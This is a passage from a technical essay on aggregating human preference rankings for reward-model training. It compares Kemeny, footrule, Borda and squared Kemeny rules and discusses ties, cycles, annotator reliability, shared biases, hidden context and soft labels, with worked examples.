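The Markov-chain methods rank results by how often a random walk visits them. In the fourth method, the walk picks another result at random and moves there if most of the engines that returned both rank it higher. On the five comparisons above, the walk always ends at A. Removing A and repeating the process gives B, then C, then D, so the final order contradicts none of the comparisons.

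Dwork and colleagues concluded that scaled footrule was a very good heuristic, and for long lists the evidence supports them. In a list of 100, the scaled positions start at 0.01, so the flaw that affects pairs barely matters. But the test measured how well each merged ranking fitted the lists, not whether it put better pages first. It also left out the Kemeny ranking, so we can't tell how close 0.112 is to the minimum. About two-thirds of the pages came from only one engine, which makes it easier to fit all the lists at once. Borda's poor result partly reflects how hard it is to score pages that an engine did not return. Dwork and colleagues note that every way of assigning those scores gives undesirable results in some cases.

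### Top lists

A top list contains more information than a partial ranking of the same length, because every omitted output counts as worse than every listed one. This extra information restores both the guarantee and the fast algorithm. Mathieu and Mauras call their version FOOTRULE+.

To compare a top list with a consensus, they add the missing outputs to the bottom of the list in the same order as the consensus. The result is a complete ranking, so K ≤ F ≤ 2K holds, and the added outputs create no disagreements among themselves. The completed list now depends on the consensus, which might seem to rule out matching. However, when one ranking changes into another, the outputs that move down and those that move up cover the same total number of places. F is therefore twice the total downward movement from the annotator's list to the consensus. An omitted output never moves down, because its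 place in the completed list is at least as low as its place in the consensus. So only listed outputs count, and the cost of placing c at position p is

$$C(c,p) = \sum_{i:\, \tau_i(c) < p} \big(p - \tau_i(c)\big)$$

The sum covers annotators who listed c above position p. It depends only on c's own position, so matching finds the lowest total.

The guarantee still allows a Condorcet winner to come second, as in the eight-item example from the second section. Of the ten annotators, one lists C, E, A, G; two list C, A, D, E; three list D, A, E, B; and four list F, A, B, C. Majorities prefer A to every other item, but nobody puts it first. Nine annotators put A second and one puts it third, so A incurs no penalty in second place. FOOTRULE+ ranks D first. Local Kemenization moves A above D, which lowers the average number of disagreements per annotator from 5.8 to 5.4. It doesn't reach the minimum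 of 5.1 because majorities prefer D to B, B to C and C to D.

Sorting outputs by average position can put the wrong output first. If 999 annotators list only A and one ranks B above A, B's average position is 1 and A's is 1.001, so B comes first even though 999 of the 1,000 annotators prefer A. Sorting by how often each output appears can fail in the same way. If 999 annotators rank A above B and one lists only B, B comes first because it appears on every list and A does not. Mathieu and Mauras show that grouping outputs by roughly how often they appear, then sorting each group by average position, keeps the total disagreement with the annotators' lists within a constant factor of the minimum.

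RepeatChoice, an algorithm by Ailon, is an alternative to FOOTRULE+ that extends the idea of copying a random annotator. It takes the lists in random order and adds each list's new outputs to the bottom of the ranking. It also has a factor of two on average, and a variant of KwikSort has a factor of 3/2. When every list is short, a method by Mathieu and Mauras can get much closer to the minimum. It sorts the outputs by how many annotators listed them, then finds the best order for the first few exactly. For lists of three, reordering the first 22 outputs is enough to come within 10% of the minimum, and 22 is few enough for the dynamic program. So a developer with many outputs and only a few favourites from each person has a better option than footrule.

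If annotators name only one favourite, Kemeny and FOOTRULE+ both rank outputs by first-place votes. An annotator whose favourite is at position p in the consensus disagrees with it on p − 1 pairs, and FOOTRULE+ gives the same penalty. Under Mallows noise, first-place votes give little information about the weaker outputs. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion under a different model, where each output has a true utility that annotators perceive with random error. It proves that learning a ranking from winners alone is intrinsically harder than learning it from full rankings, because the number of responses needed depends on how often the least likely winner comes first.

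Two top lists can leave it unclear whether the annotators disagree. If one annotator ranks A above B and another lists neither, the second annotator's order for the pair is unknown. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, give such pairs a penalty of 0 on an optimistic view or 1/2 on a neutral one. They show that many distances between top lists lie within constant factors of one another, so a ranking that matching finds to be optimal for one distance is within a constant factor of optimal for the others. If the consensus ranks every output, however, the penalty for a pair that an annotator omitted is the same whichever way the consensus orders it. The penalty therefore adds the same amount to every candidate ranking's total distance, which brings the ratios between these totals closer to one without improving any ranking.

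Before using any of these methods, a developer needs to know why outputs are missing from a ranking. If an annotator saw only C and D out of nine outputs, treating C > D as a top list would place both above the other seven, adding fourteen judgments the annotator never made.

### Ties

Annotators may also rank every output but leave some tied. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *The Nearest Neighbor Spearman Footrule Distance for Bucket, Interval, and Partial Orders*, break each tie in whatever way brings the ranking closest to the consensus. They prove that K ≤ F ≤ 2K still holds but finding the footrule ranking becomes NP-hard. The method behind FOOTRULE+ works only when the tied outputs are all at the bottom, because outputs tied in the middle can move down as well as up.

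With ties, Kendall distance becomes the starting point for approximating the footrule ranking, whereas footrule is usually a shortcut to Kemeny. Ailon's 2010 algorithms come within a factor of 2 of the lowest Kendall cost, or 1.5 on average with a randomised method. Brandenburg and colleagues use these results to approximate the footrule ranking within factors of 4 and 3 respectively.

Another approach gives tied outputs their average position. If B and C tie for second and third, both get 2.5, and matching works again. *Comparing Partial Rankings* (Fagin, Kumar, Mahdian, Sivakumar and Vee, 2006) proves the factor of two for this version, provided each tied pair counts as half a disagreement. Ties add the same amount to every strict consensus ranking's total disagreement, so they do not affect which ranking is best, but they do weaken the guarantee. If annotators tie 25% of all pairs and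 the Kemeny ranking contradicts their choices on another 10%, the guarantee allows the footrule ranking to contradict them on up to 32.5%, rather than 20%.

All these methods assume that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. This often fails when people judge pairs separately. Two small differences that an annotator ignores can add up to one that the annotator notices. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) combined crowdworkers' judgments of search results and found that A tied with C in only 32% of such triples on average.

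The consensus can also contain ties, which would let a developer leave near-equal outputs out of reward-model training. Finding the best consensus with ties is NP-hard as well. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (Wang, Alfaro and Bengs, 2025) adapted Borda and Copeland to tie outputs with close scores. When the rankings were incomplete, these simple rules consistently beat the leading approximation on standard prediction benchmarks.

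### Annotators who contradict themselves

An annotator who compares outputs two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These answers don't give the outputs positions, so footrule distance can't be calculated from them. Kemeny aggregation can still add them to the pairwise vote counts. In the original five-annotator example, each pairwise majority supported the ranking ABC by three to two. If a sixth annotator gives the cyclic answers above, A leads B and B leads C by four to two, while A and C are tied. ABC is still the only Kemeny ranking, with 7 pairwise disagreements, while every other ranking has at least 9.

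Kemeny also keeps its statistical justification. If annotators submit every answer, even when their answers form a cycle, and each answer is independently correct with the same probability p > 1/2, the probability of all the answers under a proposed true ranking is

$$p^{\text{agreements}}(1-p)^{\text{disagreements}}$$

The Kemeny ranking maximises this, whether or not the answers contain cycles or cover every pair.

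No published study seems to report how often one person's preferences between model outputs form cycles, and most datasets could not reveal cycles. Two outputs per prompt are too few for a cycle, and a submitted ranking cannot contain one. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), for example, experts ranked three reports and the researchers derived the three pairwise results from each ranking, so those results are consistent by construction. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* did collect separate comparisons of six answers, but paired each answer only with its two neighbours in a ring, so no group of three answers had all its pairs compared. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but reports transitivity only for model judges.

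Repeat judgments give a rough estimate of how often cycles occur. If an annotator compares each pair of three outputs and each answer is independently correct with probability p, a cycle occurs with probability p(1 − p). The annotator gives the same answer to a repeated comparison with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the cycle rate is half the rate at which people change their answers. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply cycles in about 16% of triples. The true rate is probably lower, because most triples include at least one easy pair and people may remember their earlier answers.

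The best direct human evidence comes from judgments of search results. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* cites an earlier study in which at least 98% of a single judge's triples were transitive. Its own combined crowd judgments were transitive more than 90% of the time when workers could not call ties. For comparison, Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, gives the rates expected from random guessing. Without ties, six of the eight possible sets of answers about three outputs are transitive, or 75%. With ties, 13 of 27 are, or 48%.

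Model judges also contradict themselves, at rates that vary with the task. Jahan and colleagues found contradictions in 4.7% to 15.3% of tests. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found rates of 0.8% to 4.1% when four older models, including GPT-4o mini, compared summaries. These contradictions clustered in a few documents, and repairing the cycles barely changed the overall rankings. Similarity between outputs may explain some of the variation. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo was generally less consistent when the models it compared were closer in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less consistent throughout.

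It is easy to check a particular annotator who has compared every pair. In each transitive triple, exactly one output beats the other two. If output c won w(c) comparisons, then

$$\text{cyclic triples} = \binom{m}{3} - \sum_c \frac{w(c)\,(w(c)-1)}{2}$$

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) converts this count into a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Random answers score above 0 on average, because they make only a quarter of triples cyclic. With nine outputs, their average score is 0.3.

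A careful annotator can still have a high cycle rate. Amidei gives the example of someone who judges two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third on fluency. Each answer is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. Amidei therefore considers the cycle rate less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, which annotators for preference datasets are usually asked to judge. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for cycles in human preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains models' apparent inconsistency as a mixture of several individually consistent orderings. If an annotator's answers mix orderings in this way, no single ranking represents the annotator well, and a Kemeny ranking only minimizes the number of answers it contradicts.

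Developers can deal with cycles before training. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model fitted to trusted human judgments. Unlike Kemeny aggregation, this uses outside evidence to decide which label is wrong, so it also carries over any errors in that reward model. Asking annotators for a ranking avoids cycles altogether but hides the inconsistency. Someone torn between grammar and fluency will still submit an order, which won't show that a different one seemed just as good.

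### Which outputs annotators compare

When annotators see only some outputs, an output's position depends on which others it was shown with. Suppose the true order is ABCD, annotators make no mistakes, and the developer always shows A with B and C with D. B always comes second and C always comes first, so any rule that uses only positions will put C above B. Under Kemeny aggregation, the six rankings that fit all these answers tie, including ABCD. One correct comparison of B and C then makes ABCD the only Kemeny ranking, but C will still have a better average position than B if annotators have already judged the original pairs several times.

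Training directly on the comparisons also accounts for which opponents each output faced, because the Bradley-Terry fit chooses scores that make each output's expected wins against those opponents equal its observed wins.

Random assignment removes the bias against outputs that face strong opponents, but each output still needs enough comparisons for differences in its opponents' strength to average out. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), each evaluator judged a random 170 of the 8,385 possible pairs among 130 texts, on each of several criteria. A text appeared in fewer than three of an evaluator's comparisons on average, so its win count depended heavily on which opponents it faced. Only about three groups of three texts per evaluator would have had all their pairs compared, so the data gave little evidence of whether an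 evaluator's answers formed cycles. No two evaluators judged the same pair, which ruled out the usual measures of agreement between them.

Uneven assignment can distort Kemeny aggregation too, when majorities form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, C beats A by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 9 to 1, because the developer sent the first two pairs to many more people. The Kemeny ranking is CAB, which contradicts 89 judgments, compared with 101 for both ABC and BCA. It places C above B, despite the 90% preference for B, because only ten people judged that pair. Active sampling can produce counts like these because it collects more judgments on close pairs.

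Using percentages instead of counts would make ABC and BCA tie for best, and both put B above C. But if every answer is equally reliable, as the likelihood above assumes, the counts are correct, because a hundred answers provide more evidence than ten. Percentages make more sense if the aim is to represent what a population wants, although a percentage based on ten people is uncertain.

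## Where do the assumptions about annotator disagreement fail?

The Kemeny ranking is the most likely true ranking only if the outputs have one true order, annotators are equally likely to misjudge every pair, all annotators are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. Preference data on model outputs gives reason to doubt all four assumptions. A developer can allow for differences in accuracy by weighting annotators. Shared biases and conflicting values are harder to handle, because the developer can't detect them from the rankings alone.

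### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* classifies the causes of annotator disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers kept the pairs on which annotators chose different responses, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. That left 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each.

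| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

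The last row covers the language model's mistakes, which some annotators miss or consider less serious. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error.

That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, but two responses can differ in length without that being why people disagreed. Their filter also removed many mild disagreements, which are the most likely to be random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and that much inconsistency would also agree 68% of the time. This is between the agreement rates Anthropic and OpenAI reported for different people, so random inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement in preference data, although the studies used different tasks.

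*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of disagreement in language annotation, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic part. A developer would need repeated judgments from the same people to tell the two apart, but few datasets contain such judgments.

### Some pairs are harder than others

Kemeny aggregation counts reversing two nearly identical outputs as one disagreement, the same as putting an obviously bad output above a good one. If annotators order a pair correctly with probability p, finding the most likely ranking requires weighting each vote on that pair by ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 0.2 for a pair that people get right 55% of the time and 2.9 for one they get right 95% of the time, so one vote on the easier pair should count as much as about fifteen on the harder one.

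These weights change the result only if the majorities form a cycle. Otherwise, the majority order has the fewest disagreements on every pair, so it remains the best ranking for any positive weights.

This argument treats each pair's difficulty as known in advance. In practice, difficulty probably depends on how far apart the two outputs are in quality. Freedman (2026) points out in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that under the standard Bradley-Terry type of model, mistakes are more likely when the difference in reward is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, which is also consistent with this.

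If annotators' errors depend on the quality gap between two outputs, comparisons with a third output also help to order the pair. Suppose A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C unanimously. The unanimous result suggests that B is much better than C, and A's narrow win over C suggests that A is only slightly better than C, so B may well be better than A. A Bradley-Terry fit uses this indirect evidence, but Kemeny aggregation doesn't. The result that the Kemeny ranking is the most likely one therefore depends on an error model that real preference data may not follow.

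Annotators also seem to find some of the same items difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people, and with one another, mainly on the texts that divided human coders. The annotators classified texts rather than choosing between outputs, so this is only indirect evidence.

Majority-vote labels remove information about annotator disagreement from a reward model's training data. In *Diverging Preferences*, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured response an average win probability of 79% on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and still gave 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every annotator's label lowered these averages to 67% and 58%.

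Another approach is to penalize some errors more than others. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024) proposes a family of weighted distances, partly because Kendall distance treats all alternatives alike. *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, by Kumar and Vassilvitskii, adds item and position weights to both Kendall and footrule distance and shows that a variant of the Diaconis-Graham inequality still holds. These weights can express how much a mistake matters, but a developer would still have to find out which pairs are hard.

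### Some annotators are more reliable than others

The same formula applies to annotators. If annotator i orders each pair correctly with probability pᵢ, the likeliest ranking minimises a weighted disagreement cost in which that annotator's weight is

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. One 90% annotator therefore outweighs five 60% annotators combined. In a group of those six, the 90% annotator has more than half the total weight, so weighted Kemeny and weighted footrule both return that annotator's ranking unchanged.

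The factor-two guarantee still holds when each annotator's whole ranking has a fixed, non-negative weight wᵢ, provided both consensus rankings use the same weights. Multiplying each annotator's inequality K ≤ F ≤ 2K by wᵢ and summing gives the earlier chain of inequalities with weighted totals. Matching still finds the footrule ranking, because the weights only rescale each annotator's contribution to the costs.

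Negative weights break the proof, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. An annotator who is right 30% of the time would get a negative weight, because reversing their answers would make them right 70% of the time. The developer can instead reverse that annotator's ranking and give it a positive weight, and the guarantee then applies to the altered profile. The proof also fails if an annotator's weight varies from pair to pair, as it would if a developer trusted a nurse more on medical accuracy than on writing style.

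Developers rarely know how accurate their annotators are. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate this. Their method starts with a guess at the correct labels, measures how often each annotator matches them, gives more weight to those who match more often, revises the labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses the same kind of algorithm to fit a model of how users behave when they compare outputs.

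Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, say that existing methods treat a vote of 3 to 2 the same as a vote of 5 to 0. They instead estimate how often each annotator chooses each answer, including a tie, for each possible true preference, and give pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. If the five annotators are equally reliable, the agreement score is 0.03 for a 3 to 2 vote and 1 for a 5 to 0 vote. But the last step of the formula gives every pair at least half the maximum weight, even when the vote is evenly split.

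Most preference data has only one judgment per pair, so annotators can't be checked directly against each other. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by using the language model in training as a second opinion. Suppose an annotator is 90% reliable, but the model gives that annotator's choice only a 30% chance of being the better output. The probability that the label is correct is then

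$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

Training counts the label as 79% support for the annotator's choice and 21% for the other output. An annotator's reliability is the average probability given to their choices across all their labels.

Cao and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref, whose training data was labelled by 227 annotators. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges outputs, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. However, Mistral 7B improved more, from 28.5% to 35.5%, on a dataset with no annotator identities, where the method treated all labels as coming from one person. The improvement on MultiPref may therefore come from giving less weight to doubtful labels rather than from distinguishing good annotators from bad ones.

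*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a trust value for each annotator, which can be negative if the annotator consistently prefers the worse option. Reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value fits the data equally well, so the comparisons alone can't show which version is right. The method needs reliable annotators to outnumber adversarial ones. When they did, it found the correct direction in about 99% of synthetic tests. It also improved results on four simulated control tasks, but the researchers didn't test it on language model outputs.

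### Shared biases make a wrong consensus look stronger

If annotators make independent mistakes and are right more often than not, adding annotators makes the majority more accurate. But if they share a bias, adding annotators can make it less accurate. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one, but each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the long one. The majority is then wrong 68% of the time with five annotators, 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101.

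Response length is a realistic example of where assumptions about annotator disagreement could fail. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier evidence that preference labels favour longer responses overall, but finds that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

Even without a consistent bias like this, related errors reduce the value of extra annotators. If the correlation between any two annotators' errors is ρ, then n annotators give an average about as precise as

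$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 annotators are worth about 4.3 independent ones, and no number of annotators is worth more than five.

Kemeny, footrule and Borda can't correct a bias that most annotators share, because these methods use only the rankings. If everyone ranks the outputs by length, all three return that order with zero total disagreement, so the factor-two guarantee gives a bound of zero even though the ranking is biased. Estimating reliability could make the problem worse by giving the most weight to annotators who share the bias.

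High agreement between model judges is easy to mistake for accuracy. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The models may have been more accurate, or they may have learned similar habits from similar training data. Agreement also varies with the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. A developer who suspects a shared bias needs outside evidence, such as questions with known answers or pairs of responses that differ only in length.

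### Three annotators against two

The assumption of one true order fails if annotators want different things. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Micha (2025) argues that fitting a Bradley-Terry model treats people's choices as noisy estimates of one shared truth, even though people can legitimately disagree because their values differ.

The altered example from the first section, in which three annotators rank the outputs ABC and two rank them BCA, could describe such a difference in values. The table gives three of the six possible consensus rankings. The other three do worse on every measure.

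| Consensus | Disagreement cost | Sum of footrule distances | Sum of squared Kendall distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | **4** | **8** | 8 |
| BAC | 5 | 10 | **5** |
| BCA | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Kemeny and footrule both return ABC, the ranking of the three annotators, while Borda, with scores of 6, 7 and 2, returns BAC.

Kemeny and footrule behave like medians. The median of five numbers doesn't change if the two largest become much larger. Likewise, if three of five annotators submit ABC, it remains the consensus whatever order the other two submit. This protects the result from careless or malicious annotators, but it also means that the rankings of 40% of the group can have no effect. Borda adds up positions, so it behaves like an average, and every annotator's ranking affects the scores.

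The case for putting A first is that most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. If the outputs have one true order and every pair is equally hard to judge, ABC is also the order most likely to be correct. Borda's choice of B also depends on C, which isn't a serious contender. Without C, A would win by three to two. If we add a near-copy of C that everyone ranks just below the original, B gets 12 points and A gets 9. This matters for language models because they often produce several similar outputs for the same prompt.

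Borda also gives the majority a reason to misreport. If two of the three ABC annotators submit ACB instead, A wins with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4.

The argument for putting B first is that every annotator places it first or second, while two of the five put A last. If each step down the ranking lowers an annotator's satisfaction by the same amount, B satisfies the group more overall than A does. But rankings don't record how large these steps are. The three ABC annotators might think A is far better than B, in which case A could be better for the group.

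If the annotators are trying to judge the same thing, such as factual accuracy, the case for A seems stronger to me than the case for B only when errors are equally likely on every pair.

If annotators want different things, choosing between A and B means deciding whose preferences should count, which can't be settled with a statistical model.

Estimating reliability can make that decision without anyone noticing. If a method took ABC as the true ranking for this prompt, the two BCA annotators would be wrong on two of the three pairs. Their weights would be negative, so the method would reverse their rankings. The effect would be weaker with many prompts, because people with different values still agree on many pairs, but a consistent minority can still look like poor annotators.

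Freedman proposes making the choice of voting rule explicit. The method learns a separate reward model for each person, has a jury of these models rank several outputs, and picks a winner with the chosen rule. In tests with simulated annotators, changing the rule could change the outcome substantially.

### Squared Kemeny

The last column of the table points to the squared Kemeny rule, a compromise between Kemeny and Borda. This rule minimises the sum of squared Kendall distances, so one large disagreement counts more than several small ones. In the example it returns BAC, which disagrees with each annotator on exactly one pair.

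John Kemeny proposed both the ordinary and squared versions of his rule in 1959, calling them the median and the mean. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, revived the squared version, which later researchers had almost entirely ignored. In their example, a traveller sorts hotels with a weight of 60% on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location, but the ordinary rule would sort them by price alone.

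When a profile contains only two different rankings, squared Kemeny divides the pairs they disagree on in proportion to the rankings' weights. Lederer and colleagues illustrate this with six real hotels, whose order by price and order by review score differ on ten pairs. With a weight of 70% on price, the result follows the price order on seven of those pairs and the review order on three. They also prove that squared Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies this property and three standard ones.

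Squared Kemeny protects minorities less when there are more than two rankings. On long lists, its consensus disagrees with the rankings of a group holding a share α of the weight on at most about √(1/(4α)) of all pairs, on average. For a group with 40% of the weight, this limit is 79% of pairs, whereas ordinary Kemeny could return the exact reverse of what the group wants. In simulations where three-quarters of the rankings came from one cluster and a quarter from another, Kemeny's result lay inside the larger cluster, while squared Kemeny's lay between the two.

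Unlike standard Kemeny, squared Kemeny doesn't guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first. It also needs each annotator's whole ranking, so a developer can't compute it from pooled pairwise comparisons. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) considers using the squared objective to choose a single scoring rule for all items, which is closer to what a reward model does.

### Hidden context

A reward model's inputs usually don't include who made each judgment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes an annotator's identity, values and momentary mistakes, and the task instructions. In Anthropic's HH dataset, for example, some comparisons are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but a model trained on both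 isn't given the criterion used for each comparison.

They prove that the Borda result from the first section holds for any hidden context. If all pairs are equally common and each output can take any reward, a Bradley-Terry fit orders outputs by Borda score, because the fit matches each output's predicted wins to its actual wins. Their proof adds a small penalty on large rewards to keep the rewards finite even when annotators are unanimous.

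In the three-against-two example, B's fitted reward is about 0.3 higher than A's and 1.5 higher than C's. The model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, but 60% do. It also predicts that 78% prefer A to C, but 60% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, but all of them do. Each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, because no set of rewards can match all three shares.

Changing the voting rule doesn't always help. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by one unit and the other 20% better off by ten. Mentioning it would benefit users by 1.2 units on average, but Kemeny, footrule and Borda would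 all rank the response without it first, because with only two responses each rule ranks the majority's choice first.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) measured how much pooling people with different tastes can distort a reward model. With 200,000 training examples, the angle between the standard fit and the target reward was about 63 degrees, and a different loss reduced it to 41 degrees. Dividing people into two groups with separate rewards also beat the standard fit, but results got worse with three or five groups.

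### Majority cycles

If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can agree with all three majorities. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, rewards can match every majority if and only if there are no cycles. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer needs to check only groups of three outputs.

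Cycles become much less common as annotators agree more. When Liu and colleagues randomly chose the share of people holding each of the six possible orders of three outputs, about 6% of profiles had a cycle. If three annotators each rank three outputs at random, 5.6% of profiles have one. Under the Mallows model, this falls to 2.1% when any two annotators agree on average on 63% of pairs, and to 0.7% when they agree on 73%.

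Longer lists have more chances for a cycle. Nine outputs contain 84 groups of three, and three annotators ranking at random would produce an average of 4.7 cycles among them. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of outputs grows, even if some outputs are better than others, as long as the differences in quality stay within fixed limits. But a cycle among mediocre outputs may not matter to a developer who mainly wants the best one. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly than the chance of avoiding cycles. With three annotators, it roughly halves each time the number of outputs quadruples. These results come from probability models, not from counts of cycles in preference data.

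When majority preferences among three options form a cycle, Kemeny aggregation goes against the smallest majority. Suppose three annotators rank the options ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. Kemeny aggregation returns ABC, so C finishes last even though most annotators prefer it to A.

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that aims for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture beats on average, so it doesn't require a single order. Here the mixture is A three-sevenths of the time, B one-seventh and C three-sevenths. C appears as often as A, although Kemeny ranks C last.

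Even without cycles, a Bradley-Terry fit can contradict a majority, as it does in the three-against-two example. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies two cases in which it doesn't, when exactly one annotator judges each pair and when the developer replaces several judgments on a pair with their majority vote. In both cases every pair has one recorded winner, so an output that beats all the others has the most wins and gets the highest reward. Micha notes that this kind of result depends on how flexible the reward model is. If the reward must be a linear function of an output's features, the fit can contradict the majorities and can even rank one output below another that every annotator considers worse.

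The result for single judgments is also weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" it respects for each pair is one annotator's choice. Suppose a developer assigns each pair in the three-against-two example to a randomly chosen annotator. B always beats C, while A has a 60% chance of beating B and an independent 60% chance of beating C. A therefore wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the results form a cycle the other 24% of the time. The fit respects the recorded winners, but it puts B first more often than A even though most of the annotators prefer A.

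## Does a consensus ranking make a better training signal than the raw comparisons?

On the evidence so far, a consensus ranking is usually not a better training signal than the raw comparisons. It keeps the order of the outputs but discards the size of each majority, which a Bradley-Terry reward model needs to set the gaps between rewards. Consensus labels have an advantage when annotators don't behave as the model assumes, but nobody seems to have shown that a Kemeny or footrule consensus of people's rankings trains a better reward model than the rankings themselves.

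### What a consensus label leaves out

Suppose 100 annotators compare two outputs. If they split 51 to 49, the Bradley-Terry model fits their votes with a reward gap of ln(51/49), or 0.04. If they split 99 to 1, the gap is 4.6. A consensus ranking gives the same label in both cases because it records the order of the outputs but not the size of the majority.

If a share p of annotators prefer the first output, and Δ is its reward minus the other's, the loss on the pair is

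$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − p, so training widens the gap until σ(Δ) equals p. A hard label sets p to 1. When the two rewards start out equal, the slope is −0.01 for the 51 to 49 split, −0.49 for the 99 to 1 split and −0.5 for a hard label. The hard label therefore pushes the 51 to 49 pair apart fifty times as strongly as the actual vote share would. Training on a hard label also keeps widening the gap, because σ(Δ) never reaches 1.

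This may not matter to a developer who only picks the best of several outputs, because that choice depends only on the order of the rewards. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them. In the usual set-up, a penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds of one output against another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. With β = 1, that factor is 1.04 for the close vote and 99 for the lopsided one.

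A developer can keep this information by training on vote shares, known as soft labels, or on every annotator's comparisons separately. For a Bradley-Terry model the two are equivalent, because n annotators' losses on a pair sum to n times the soft-label loss. But they differ if some pairs have more annotators than others, or if the developer scatters one prompt's comparisons across training steps, which made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. Soft labels are also common in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that those labels encode the larger model's confidence, whereas annotators' vote shares encode how ambiguous the task is.

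Listwise losses use a whole ranking at once. They treat it as a series of choices from the top, so the probability of ABC is

$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) uses such a loss to learn a reward for each token from a ranking of several texts. The method does not depend on where the ranking came from, so a developer could supply either a consensus ranking or one person's.

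The table applies each option to the original five-annotator example, in which one annotator ranks the outputs ABC, two rank them ACB and two rank them BCA.

| Training signal | Order | Rewards of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny ranking as hard labels | ABC | No finite values |
| Footrule ranking as hard labels | ACB | No finite values |
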